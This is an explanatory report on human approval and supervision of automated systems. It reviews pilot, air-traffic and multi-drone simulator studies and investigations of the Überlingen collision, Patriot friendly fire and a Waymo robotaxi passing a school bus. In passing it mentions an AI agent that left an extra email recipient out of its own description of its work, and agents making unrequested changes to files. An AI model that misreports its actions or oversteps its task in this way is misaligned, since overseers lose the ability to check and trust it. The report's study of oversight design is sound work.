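Olson's review, which also covers overriding, describes a 1999 simulator study of automatic loading. Pilots who used it knew less about the current state of their aircraft and were less likely to notice when they were cleared to "descend" to an altitude above their own. Comparing the two altitudes would reveal this goal conflict, but someone who never has to handle the numbers can still miss it. When the aircraft climbed, some pilots reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot because they had lost track of their altitude.

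In an earlier experiment, *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) also sent pilots unacceptable clearances and recorded whether they noticed the error. Their results suggested, by contrast, that automatic loading might be better than manual entry. This is plausible too, because a pilot who isn't typing has more attention for judging the clearance. Whether automation helps may depend on how people use the time it saves, and an operator with eleven other drones will probably use that time to attend to the other drones.

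### Approving a summary

These results count against approval gates that show only a summary. Suppose the team controller asks for approval of plan 2 with the line "Drone A moves to the middle sector." The full plan also cancels drone C's recharging stop, because the controller calculates that C can barely finish the south without it. The summary is accurate, and the operator, who expected A to move, approves it. The operator has agreed to the goal without seeing the implementation, which is where the pilots in the experiment missed the most.

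A summary is also most likely to omit the changes that people are worst at predicting. A person or program summarizing a plan naturally starts with its purpose and mentions side effects last or not at all. The agent that left an extra email recipient out of its own description is an example.

A better request would separate the changes the operator has reason to expect from the others:

- **Requested:** drone A moves from the north to the middle.
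- **Also changes:** drone C no longer stops to recharge and will land with 12% battery.
- **Nobody assigned:** north sector.

Software can produce the second line without guessing what the operator thinks, by comparing the whole new plan with the old one and listing every change to a drone or a setting that the first line leaves out. With twelve drones that list might run to thirty items, so the designer would have to choose in advance which changes the operator can overlook. The designer can at least test that choice.

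Operators can miss information even when it is on the screen. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error missed the error because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. The line about drone C should therefore stand out from the routine changes and stay visible after approval. An operator who overlooks it in the request may then notice it while C is in the air.

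### Six practitioners and a silent aircraft

Management by exception removes the need for consent that people cannot give properly, but the supervisor then has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied that decision in air traffic control. At the time, planners wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep their distance from each other, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong.

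No such system existed, so the researchers used what they call the future-incident method. They wrote rules for the new system, based on a published proposal, as imitation pages from controllers' handbooks. Then they invented an incident that could happen under any rules, such as a radio failure, and asked experienced people to deal with it. Four working controllers, with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, took part alongside an airline dispatcher and a pilot. They worked together from static pictures of a radar screen, marked possible movements on them and talked through their options with no time limit.

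In the incident Dekker and Woods describe in most detail, two streams of traffic cross. One aircraft reports starting to climb, and then its radio and altitude reporting fail. Nobody knows how high it is or whether it will continue to its home airport. The lost radio is an anomaly, but it becomes an exception only if the other aircraft can't handle the situation themselves, and the group had no good way to tell whether they could.

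One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. Others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and might impose twice the distance needed. The group considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller could not have listened to them all. Controlling only the leading aircraft would have mixed controlled and free aircraft in the same airspace, which might have brought them closer together. A general warning was little use because nobody could tell the pilots where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the pilots could probably see the aircraft better on their own displays.

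The group had to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much freedom to take from each. It did not agree on any of these, and each choice limits the others. A controller who acts early doesn't know which aircraft will be affected and so has to include many of them, and the intervention is hard to justify because nothing has happened yet. If the controller waits, it becomes clear which aircraft matter, but the problem gets worse and there is time to give detailed instructions to only a few. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that neither training nor experience can remove it.

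In a hypothetical case, an operator is supervising twelve drones on a search when one stops reporting its position, and a collision is possible within three minutes. Each order to a drone takes the operator 20 seconds. Ordering the other eleven to land would take 220 seconds, which is too long, and would end the search. If the operator instead spends two minutes finding out which drones are in danger, 60 seconds remain for three orders, which is enough only if no more than three drones need one.

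Better controls would help with part of this. In one session, controllers suggested that telling all aircraft where not to fly would be sufficient, and easier than giving each one a route. A single command closing a block of airspace would likewise replace the eleven orders to the drones. The operator would still have to decide when the evidence justified stopping the search there.

An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, according to Dekker and Woods, because somebody has to choose the threshold. A low threshold interrupts the operator over problems that the drones would have resolved, and a high one makes the operator take over in the middle of a crisis. Dekker and Woods would prefer software that continually reports how difficult the task is for it. For example, the team controller might show that plan 2 leaves drone A a reserve of 20 minutes, then 12, then 5. The operator could ask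 why before the reserve ran out, and might not need to take over at all.

They also doubt that supervisors would learn from practice when to intervene. After a narrow escape, people start intervening earlier. But when they intervene early, they can't find out whether they needed to, so they may gradually go back to waiting longer, until they have another narrow escape.

The double bind explains the decision convincingly, but the study can't show how often supervisors would decide badly, because it involved only six people using rules they had just learned. With no time limit, the participants could debate for longer than real controllers could, but they lacked the moving radar pictures that would show real controllers what the silent aircraft did next. Dekker and Woods report the same trade-offs in their sessions on thunderstorms, turbulence and a loss of cabin pressure, so the radio failure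 is less likely to be a special case.

### From cockpits to teams of agents

The pilots in these experiments were trained professionals, but they still struggled to know what to expect from an autopilot. An operator who sees a newly computed plan is unlikely to find this easier. Longer training may not help much, since the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment two decades later failed to resolve most conflicts despite recent practice.

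Judging a whole plan can be difficult for pilots too. Olson describes a study in which pilots often followed risky suggestions from a flight-planning aid that did not account for where bad weather was heading. The team controller that has no information about the ground party has the same weakness.

Other differences make the comparison less discouraging. Aircraft of that period had small, crowded displays, but a designer starting afresh can show a plan on a map. A descending aircraft also can't stop while the pilot thinks, whereas a code change can usually wait, so time pressure may matter much less to a programmer. However, an agent asked to fix one fault may still make unexpected changes, such as altering a file the programmer never thought to open.

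Problems are also more frequent in the experiments than in daily work. All eight descents in the consent experiment contained a conflict, so a pilot who had found two or three would have had good reason to look for more. A drone operator might approve several hundred sound plans before a bad one arrives, and could well be less likely to detect it. Eight descents are also too few to show how attention changes over a long shift.

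The two lines of research do not establish whether management by consent or management by exception is safer. Olson and Sarter varied the conditions under which pilots gave consent, while Dekker and Woods studied only management by exception, with different people and a different task. A direct comparison would give the same operators the same faulty plans, with half requiring approval and half going ahead after a countdown unless the operator vetoed them. It would count the faulty plans that went ahead and measure how long good plans waited.

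## Simulator experiments with one operator and many vehicles

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) came close to directly comparing management by consent with management by exception. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a target-finding task, using these two modes and manual control. The software's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which. Participants performed clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative.

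This result gives limited support to approval gates, because only twelve people took part and four drones produce a short queue of requests. With twelve drones, waiting times would climb steeply and the advantage might disappear.

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, an army review by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), cites Ruff's experiment to support the more general point that the more manual work vehicles need, the fewer one person can supervise. In another experiment it describes, operators could redirect up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance fell. Studies of air traffic controllers had put the limit at 17 aircraft, while some drone researchers found lower limits.

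An operator may also handle the traffic well and still misjudge the advice. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which an occasionally unreliable program helped people find faults in a simulated system while they did other work. The program improved their overall performance, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

### A planner that asks every 30 seconds

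In these experiments the software advised a person, but a team controller also replans, and each new plan can mean another request. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested the effect of more frequent requests in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. A second paper on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* by Cummings, How and colleagues, explains how the system works.

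The operator approves a list of tasks, such as searching an area or following a target, and the vehicles then divide the tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle works out how much a task would add to the score of its own plan and bids that amount. Neighbouring vehicles compare bids, the highest bidder gets the task, and the bidding continues until no two vehicles claim the same task. Four vehicles can divide ten tasks in under a second.

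The operator must approve every new task list, but the vehicles may then swap tasks without asking. Approval therefore covers what the team does but not which vehicle does it. In the search for the hiker, the operator would approve "search the middle sector first". The operator could not give drone A the mistaken order, because the system takes no orders for single vehicles, but could still wrongly believe that some drone was searching the north.

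When the planner has a better plan, a button turns green and a sound plays. Pressing the button opens a screen with the current plan, the proposed plan and a working copy that the operator can change. Each plan appears as a shape, which fills with more colour the more area and tasks the plan covers. The operator can drag a task that the planner left out into the working copy, but it pops back out if the vehicles lack the time or fuel for it. The operator then accepts a plan or keeps the current one. While the operator does nothing, the vehicles carry on with the last approved task list.

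The 31 participants trained for about half an hour and then ran three ten-minute missions, supervising two drones, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. They found, classified and tracked moving targets, approved any missile launch, and answered text messages from a command centre. The prompts came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 or 5 times per mission. The planner could produce a new plan roughly every ten seconds, but the researchers held the extra ones back. Participants could also open the planning screen without a prompt.

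Cummings and colleagues found that rapid replanning can cause high workload and therefore poorer system performance. Operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans added to their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude towards drones. People who played video games tended to work with the planner more, and they performed better.

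Only 9 of the 31 participants followed the instruction to look at a new plan when prompted. The researchers called them "consenters", a confusing name because every participant worked under management by consent. These nine consented to the timing of the prompts, but they changed about 30% of the plans they saw. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse.

### Disagreeing about when to replan

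An operator and a team controller can agree on everything about the current plan and still disagree on whether it needs replacing. None of the four kinds of plan mismatch described earlier covers this case.

The planner counts a plan that scores 1% higher as better, but the operator may be content with the current plan and resent the interruption. An operator can also have a good reason to replan when the controller's score hasn't changed. For example, the operator may hear that a ground party has searched the north sector on foot before anyone has entered the report.

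Replanning too often also affects the vehicles. An operator who keeps forcing new plans to speed up the search could be slowing it down without realizing it. In this system, the vehicles looked for new targets in the spare time between their assigned tasks, and newly created tasks waited for the next approved plan. Cummings and colleagues think this is probably why, when the planner ran without operator input, the vehicles searched more area if the prompts were further apart.

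The experiment doesn't prove that following the prompts made the nine consenters successful, because the participants chose for themselves whether to follow them. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience. They might have done better at any task on a screen. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to follow the prompts or to replan when they liked.

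### What operators added to the plans

Cummings and colleagues also measured what the planner achieves when the operator approves every plan. One person ran 27 missions, opened every proposed plan, accepted it (usually within half a second) and never changed a plan or added a search task. The table compares the nine consenters with this perfectly obedient operator.

| Measure | Result for the nine consenters |
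|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no clear difference at 120 |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every rate, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent tracking known targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

The consenters were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies had found that performance drops.

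People helped judge which areas were worth searching again, but they didn't help with tracking, which depends on fast calculation. Operators who approved every plan without thought found up to a third fewer targets.

The comparison favors the human operators in two ways. It sets only the best nine of 31 participants against the planner, so a typical operator would add less. Participants could also create search tasks at any time without going through the approval gate, while the obedient operator never created any. If most of the improvement came from those extra tasks, a system that started its plans without asking but let people add tasks would have found nearly as many targets. The experiment therefore supports using the operator's knowledge more strongly than it supports requiring the operator's approval.

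### Letting operators set the rate

If prompts come at the wrong moments, one response is to let the operator control them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial to the same simulator that let operators set the time between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turn prompts off. Each of 29 operators ran three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

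They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value strongly influenced their settings. When the dial started at 30 or 45 seconds, the median operator's average setting over the mission matched the starting value. It differed much only when the dial started at 120 seconds, falling to about 93. Participants in the earlier experiment had also found it hard to wait two minutes between plans, and Clare and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason.

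The dial made workload independent of the starting rate, but performance still depended on it. Operators who started at 30 seconds found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time, and those who started at 45 seconds destroyed the most hostile targets.

The starting value made no significant difference to how often, on average, operators opened a new plan, so something other than the number of replans must have hurt the 30-second missions. The prompts themselves may have broken the operators' concentration, even when they didn't respond. Designers still need to consider the default, even if operators can change the rate.

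### Showing the planner's reasons

Clare's master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), reports that about 35% of the participants in the 2010 experiment said that the planner frustrated them. Some wrote that they didn't always understand what it was doing. Others understood it well enough but disagreed with it; one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Better explanations might help the first group, while the second needs a way to change the planner's priorities.

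Besides the coloured shapes, the simulator showed a graph of predicted and actual performance. It calculated the prediction with the planner's score, so the graph left out anything the score didn't include. In the search for the hiker, such a graph would have shown plan 2 doing well without indicating that the controller had no information about the ground party.

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues compared three displays in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. The simplest display showed the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also included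 the projected outcome and its uncertainty.

When the display showed more information, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more. Surprisingly, their workload and response times did not rise, even though they had more to read. Seeing the agent's reasons probably gave them a chance to notice what it had left out.

The experimental conditions made it easier to catch and reject bad plans, though. The agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave operators good reason to check its work. The screen also always showed a sensible alternative, whereas an operator who rejects plan 2 may have nothing to replace it with.

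Software that mediates between the operator and the vehicles can also help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and colleagues in which some people planned for simulated exploration robots using a "robot proxy", a program that assisted with plans and supervised the less capable robots. People with the proxy explored more efficiently and understood the robots' abilities more accurately than those without it.

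### Letting the operator change the objectives

A planner chooses between plans with an objective function, a formula that turns each plan into a score. Designers usually fix its weights in advance. An invented example for the hiker search has two terms:

score = w₁ × (chance of finding the hiker in the next 20 minutes) + w₂ × (share of battery left afterwards)

Suppose plan 2, which sends drone A to the middle at once, has a 0.6 chance of finding the hiker and leaves 0.2 of the battery. Plan 3, which recharges A first, has a 0.3 chance and leaves 0.8 of the battery. If plans are scored only on the chance of finding the hiker, plan 2 scores higher, 0.6 to 0.3. If chance and battery are weighted equally, plan 3 scores higher, 0.55 to 0.4. An operator who keeps rejecting plan 3 but can't change the weights will keep getting plans like it.

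Clare tested three versions of the planner with 30 participants. One had fixed objectives, another let the operator choose a single objective, and the third let the operator choose any combination of equally weighted objectives. Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules of engagement and one in which the rules changed during the mission.

Participants who could combine objectives rated their performance and confidence highest. They also knew more about the state of the mission, had more spare attention and adjusted the objectives less often than participants limited to one objective. But overall mission performance and workload did not differ significantly between the three versions. With only 30 people split between them, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

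The single-objective version helped with individual goals, such as finding new targets, but it also led to some rule violations, including destroying a target without permission. The operator had to approve every launch, and this approval step worked as designed, but the operator still approved a launch that the rules did not allow. This should worry anyone who relies on operator approval to control weapons.

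Adjustable objectives also bring back the problem of mode confusion. If a mode is a set of goals, as Cummings and Thornburg treat it, then a planner with selectable objectives has modes. An operator who chooses "find new targets" at 14:00 and forgets about it will see plans at 14:20 that look wrong for no apparent reason. The display could list the active objectives next to every proposed plan, which would take little space.

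In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions before take-off. The instructions gave them two goals, target value and mission time, and the plans that best met these goals came from an interface that did not let participants adjust the weights in the objective function. Yet participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control. Interviews showed that they had also considered other factors, such as risk.

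Those people did worse with more control if their instructions covered every goal that mattered, but if a sensible commander would also have cared about risk, the scoring was too narrow to judge their plans. The same doubt applies to every experiment that grades operators by a formula, since one reason for having an operator is that the formula may leave something out.

### Too little trust and too much

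Later work with the same simulator complicates the suggestion from the 2010 experiment that operators should trust the planner more. In the doctoral thesis *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) reanalyzed the 60 missions with adjustable objectives and compared the 11 that covered the most area with the 26 that covered the least.

In the missions that covered the most area, operators replanned more often, spent less time on each plan, created more search tasks and were less satisfied with the planner's proposals. Their behaviour did not differ between the missions with the most and the fewest targets found. The area result seems to contradict the finding that rapid replanning hurts performance, but the prompts worked differently. They came when the planner had a plan at least 5% better than the current one, rather than on a fixed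 timetable, so operators who replanned often may have been responding to real improvements.

A correlation of this kind can't show whether low trust made people search better or whether people who searched well noticed more of the planner's faults. Clare then ran an experiment that changed trust directly. Frequent computer gamers tended to trust the planner too much. When Clare primed some of them to trust it less, the system performed 10% better than with gamers primed to trust it more.

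The planner's strengths and weaknesses could explain both results. It assigned tasks quickly and well, but it looked only a few steps ahead when choosing where to search, so it could neglect distant areas. Operators who ignored it lost the benefit of its speed, and those who approved everything left those areas unsearched. Telling operators that the planner is weak at choosing where to search next would therefore be more useful to a rescue service than telling them simply to trust it or to question it.

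### Calling plays by name

To change weights, the operator still has to think in terms of numerical optimisation. In research that Clare and colleagues cite, people who planned drone routes thought mostly about overall goals and tactics, and less about optimisation. Delegation by plays lets the operator start from goals and tactics. A play is a named template for a team's behaviour, as in sport. The operator calls a play, fills in as many details as time allows, and leaves the rest to the software.

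For the hiker search, a play called "hold the last signal" could mean that some drone must always search the sector where the phone last made contact, even if other tasks have to wait. If drone B fails there, an operator who called the play and learns of the failure can predict, without reading plan 2, that another drone will take over. A team might need only a dozen plays, few enough for a training course to cover.

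In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) proposed a delegation interface for army robots. It has templates for missions such as reconnaissance, and the operator can plan in detail or set a few parameters and let the automation complete the plan. The operator decides how much to delegate, because automation that changes its own role without the user's knowledge may become too unpredictable to be worth having.

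The main experimental support that Freedy and colleagues cite comes from RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag in which one person supervises a team of robots. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 2005 that a flexible delegation interface improved system performance. Freedy and colleagues call this a partial validation in a relatively simple task. They warn that delegation could raise the operator's workload or slow down task switching, and that designers have often introduced interfaces that seemed helpful but later caused trouble. Their own paper describes a design and plans for testing it but contains no results.

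Clare and colleagues object that choosing from ready-made plays may be too limiting when a mission is complex and uncertain. This is a fair objection to a system that offers only plays, but a system could use plays for common cases and ordinary approval requests for unusual ones.

A more serious problem is that an operator can call a play by name without realizing that the software defines it differently, as can also happen with "plan 2". The operator might take "hold the last signal" to mean that the drone will stay in the sector until it has searched all of it, while the software lets the drone leave whenever its battery runs low. Pilots had similar trouble with named autopilot modes. Calling a play also approves in advance every plan it may produce, so the play's limits need as much care as an approval request.

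### Longer missions and failing vehicles

The results from the MIT simulator mostly agree that frequent prompts are harmful and that a person's guidance helps in a search. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate laboratories, because the experiments share a simulator, a planner and a research group, and 16 of the 29 people who used the dial had taken part in an earlier experiment.

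The participants in the dial experiment were 18 to 31 years old, and about a third had some military experience. They learned the system in roughly half an hour. Professional operators would know it far better, but the negative attitudes among participants with military experience suggest that professionals might also have habits that newcomers lack.

The missions lasted 10 to 20 minutes, whereas military drone crews can work shifts of eight or twelve hours. Even within 20 minutes, the share of time participants were busy fell from about 60% to 30%. The experiments do not show how carefully a person examines the two-hundredth plan of the day, or what happens when an urgent request arrives after three quiet hours.

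The simulated vehicles were also more reliable than real ones. The planner had no way to represent a vehicle in poor condition, and everything worked throughout the 20-minute missions, so a failure like that of Drone B's motor could not have occurred. Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, tested a similar system outdoors and examined how vehicle failures and uncertain surroundings affected it. The Norwegian course also used real drones, but at most three at a time.

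The MIT researchers measured targets found and area searched, but they did not plant dangerous plans to see whether participants would stop them. Olson and Sarter had done this with pilots, and its absence is the largest gap in the MIT work for judging an approval gate. A participant could score well by adding useful search tasks while approving a plan that sent two drones along the same route. Ruff and Mercado did include wrong advice, but so often that their participants had reason to expect it. A rescue service that wants to know whether its operators would catch one bad plan in several hundred would have to run missions long enough to present several hundred plans, with one bad plan among them.

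## Investigated accidents and incidents

Accident investigators study faults that nobody planned, while simulator experiments cover only the faults that researchers thought to include. Investigators also often have recordings of what each person said and what each machine did.

Four cases are relevant to approval gates: a mid-air collision, missile batteries that fired on friendly aircraft, a robotaxi that drove past a school bus, and a fleet of robotaxis that remained stopped while awaiting responses. Only the collision is clearly a plan mismatch. The others can superficially resemble one, but they need different remedies.

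### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes from flight recorders, cockpit voice recordings, radio traffic and radar data.

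Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without help from the ground. When two aircraft come too close, each unit first warns its crew of the traffic. If the danger grows, the units coordinate their advice, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". The air traffic controller had authority over both aircraft but could not see this joint plan.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
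|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev starts down |
| 21:35:02 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back, and its rate of descent stops increasing |
| 21:35:03 | The air traffic controller repeats the order |
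| 21:35:05 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down again |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to increase its climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The air traffic controller also had a plan, in which the Tupolev would descend and the Boeing would stay level. Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan would have moved the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it, although the controller's order came too late to keep the required distance. The aircraft would also have moved apart if the Tupolev had followed TCAS while the Boeing stayed level. Only the remaining combination, in which the Tupolev followed the controller and the Boeing followed TCAS, made both aircraft descend.

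The air traffic controller believed the order had dealt with the problem. The controller saw the Tupolev descend and turned back to a delayed Airbus that was approaching another airport and had already called twice.

The Tupolev crew had heard both instructions and had to choose between them. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot questioned the descent twice, but nobody in the cockpit said that TCAS had priority. The spoken advisory covered only their own aircraft's manoeuvre, and the BFU notes that the crew's decision did not take into account that the other aircraft was very probably receiving the opposite advice.

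The order of events may also have mattered. CASTAC's *Why Should I Obey a Machine?*, an essay by a social scientist on a NASA project about authority in air traffic control, suggests that the crew had already committed to the descent when the advisory came seven seconds later. The flight data only partly support this, because the pilot eased the descent six seconds after the advisory and pushed the nose down again only after the second order. The second order may therefore have done as much damage as the first, though the recordings can't show what the pilot would have done without it.

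The rules did little to help the crew choose. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), US regulations clearly required pilots to follow TCAS over a conflicting order, while International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations did not address the conflict. The BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. The accident therefore involved a mismatch over authority as well as over the plan.

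### The messages that did not arrive

The air traffic controller could learn about a TCAS advisory only if a pilot reported it. The Boeing's copilot was out of the seat when the advisory came, and the crew reported it 23 seconds later, when the frequency was free. Both pilots spoke at once, which garbled the start of the message. The rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on the air traffic controller's other frequency. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the Tupolev's crew never reported their advisory.

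A radar controller in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert at 21:33:24, more than two minutes before the collision, and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through. The direct lines were out of service for maintenance, and the backup line had a fault.

The maintenance also caused a case of mode confusion in the strict sense. The Zurich radar was running in a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert. The air traffic controller did not know the alert was missing, and nothing on the screen indicated it. An audible alert still worked and went off at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room noticed it.

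Only one air traffic controller was working because the second had gone to rest, a practice that the BFU says managers had tolerated for years. It is hard to say how much of the accident was due to the plan mismatch and how much to one person doing two jobs with degraded equipment. A second controller might have spotted the conflict minutes earlier, early enough that the two TCAS units would have had no conflict to resolve.

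In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whether a contrary order comes before, during or after it, unless doing so is too dangerous. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, takes the same position, with exceptions only for fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Because this rule establishes in advance whose plan applies, it works even if the air traffic controller does not know about the advisory. The BFU also called for at least two air traffic controllers on duty at all times, a clear indication when the conflict alert is unavailable, and an audible alert that continues until someone acknowledges it.

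### Showing advisories to air traffic controllers

With only a rule about priority, the air traffic controller still doesn't know what TCAS has advised. In May 2004, the BFU therefore also recommended that ICAO begin developing a way to send TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. The timeline of the Überlingen accident gives some idea of what displaying these advisories to the controller could have done.

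Showing the advisories to the air traffic controller could not have prevented the first order, which came seven seconds before them, but it might have prevented the second. If the advisory had arrived with the next radar update, and updates came every eight seconds, the slowest rate the BFU would accept for that airspace, it would have appeared between 21:34:56 and 21:35:04. The controller repeated the order at 21:35:03, which would have left at most seven seconds to notice and understand the message, and the controller missed both an audible alert and a radio call in the same half minute.

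After the second order, 29 seconds remained, which was enough time for the air traffic controller to say "follow TCAS" if the controller had still been watching. A display designed to draw attention could have made this more likely. An aircraft that dives to avoid one collision may also approach a third aircraft, which only the air traffic controller can move out of the way.

There are also serious arguments against the display. If pilots must follow TCAS whatever they hear, an air traffic controller can usually help the two aircraft most by staying silent, but a new message encourages the controller to act. A controller used to the display may also take a blank screen to mean there is no advisory, when the message is only late.

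A subtler problem is that the display would show what TCAS recommended, whether or not the pilots were following it. At Überlingen, it would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. An air traffic controller who trusted the label could have concluded that the danger had passed. A screen that reads "plan 2" while one drone is still flying plan 1 has the same problem.

The priority rule probably helps more than the display because it doesn't depend on a busy person reading a message in a few seconds. The display is worth adding if it shows the advice beside the aircraft's actual movement and marks any mismatch.

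### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is an obvious system to examine for mode confusion because it needs the operator's approval before firing in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode.

However, *The Human Side of Automation*, by the army's own researchers Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), attributes the friendly-fire engagements to another cause, "track misclassification problems". A track is the system's record of one moving object. The software assigns each track to a class, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and misclassification means that it assigned the wrong one.

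A person and a machine can then agree about everything that concerns the plan. Both treat the battery as being in the same mode, and both intend to fire at the same track. Their process models match each other, but neither matches what is in the sky. This constructed comparison shows why the difference matters for a designer:

| | Mode confusion | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's belief** | The battery will wait for approval | The track is an enemy missile |
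| **What the automation is doing** | Counting down to a launch | Preparing to fire on a friendly aircraft under the wrong label |
| **Missing message** | Which mode is active | How doubtful the label is, or independent evidence of identity |
| **Effect of an approval gate** | Removes the danger of doing nothing | Helps only if the operator can check the label |

An operator at a gate who sees nothing except the software's label will usually approve the launch that the label calls for.

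Hawley and colleagues explain why crews used the automatic mode. Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in this mode under operator supervision in both Gulf wars, and they argue that rising missile speeds make such automation indispensable. A crew that switches to automatic mode gives the computer control for as long as the threat lasts, so safety during that time depends on whether the software identifies threats correctly.

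They also review research on why a person monitoring a system may fail to catch an error. Operators who think a system is always right skip checks they would otherwise make. Someone who has been out of the loop takes longer to notice an abnormality and to act. They also cite a finding that more reliable automation does greater harm when it fails. These effects are plausible for a Patriot crew, but the research comes from other settings and can't establish what any particular crew was thinking.

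The finding that Patriot batteries misclassified aircraft does not rule out mode confusion. A battery could label an aircraft wrongly and also be in a mode that its crew did not expect. To establish mode confusion, an inquiry would need the recorded mode at launch, the operator's inputs, and testimony about what the crew expected to happen next. *The Human Side of Automation* is a primer for commanders and designers and does not reconstruct individual shootdowns in that detail. Its evidence on the Patriot cases supports the claim that human supervision can fail when operators depend on the system's own labels, but it does not show whether mode confusion occurred.

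Hawley and colleagues recommend changes but report none. They want designers to always make it clear whether the person or the computer is responsible for an action. They also favour training that covers how reliable the system is, what makes it fail and which situations bring out those failures. Simulators can provide only part of this training because they can't reproduce unknown faults.

### Austin, January 2026

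On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came from the other direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary record by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a robotaxi that sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

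Formally, a remote agent of this kind only gives information or advice, and the automated system remains responsible for driving. In practice, the exchange worked as an approval gate, because the car waited for an answer and proceeded when the answer removed its reason for waiting.

The agent was wrong about the bus, but the NTSB has not said why. The agent may have misread the picture, or may have seen other cars driving past and assumed that the signals were off. The wording of the question may also have caused the error, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that it is a school bus with its signals off, and the car may go in either case. If the software had asked separately whether the vehicle was a school bus, a wrong "no" would at least have contradicted whatever led it to ask, and it could have flagged the conflict.

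The record does not establish a plan mismatch, which would require evidence of what the agent thought the car was doing or would do after the answer. The known error concerns a fact about the street.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, includes Waymo's statement that its driving system can reject suggestions from remote staff. The Austin case casts doubt on how much protection this gives. The check is also likely to be weakest in the situations that lead the car to send a question, because its own perception is then uncertain and it has little basis for overruling the answer.

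A designer could instead have the software accept any "yes" at once but hold the car after a "no" until a second agent confirmed it. A mistaken "yes" only delays the car, while a mistaken "no" sends it past children who may be crossing the road.

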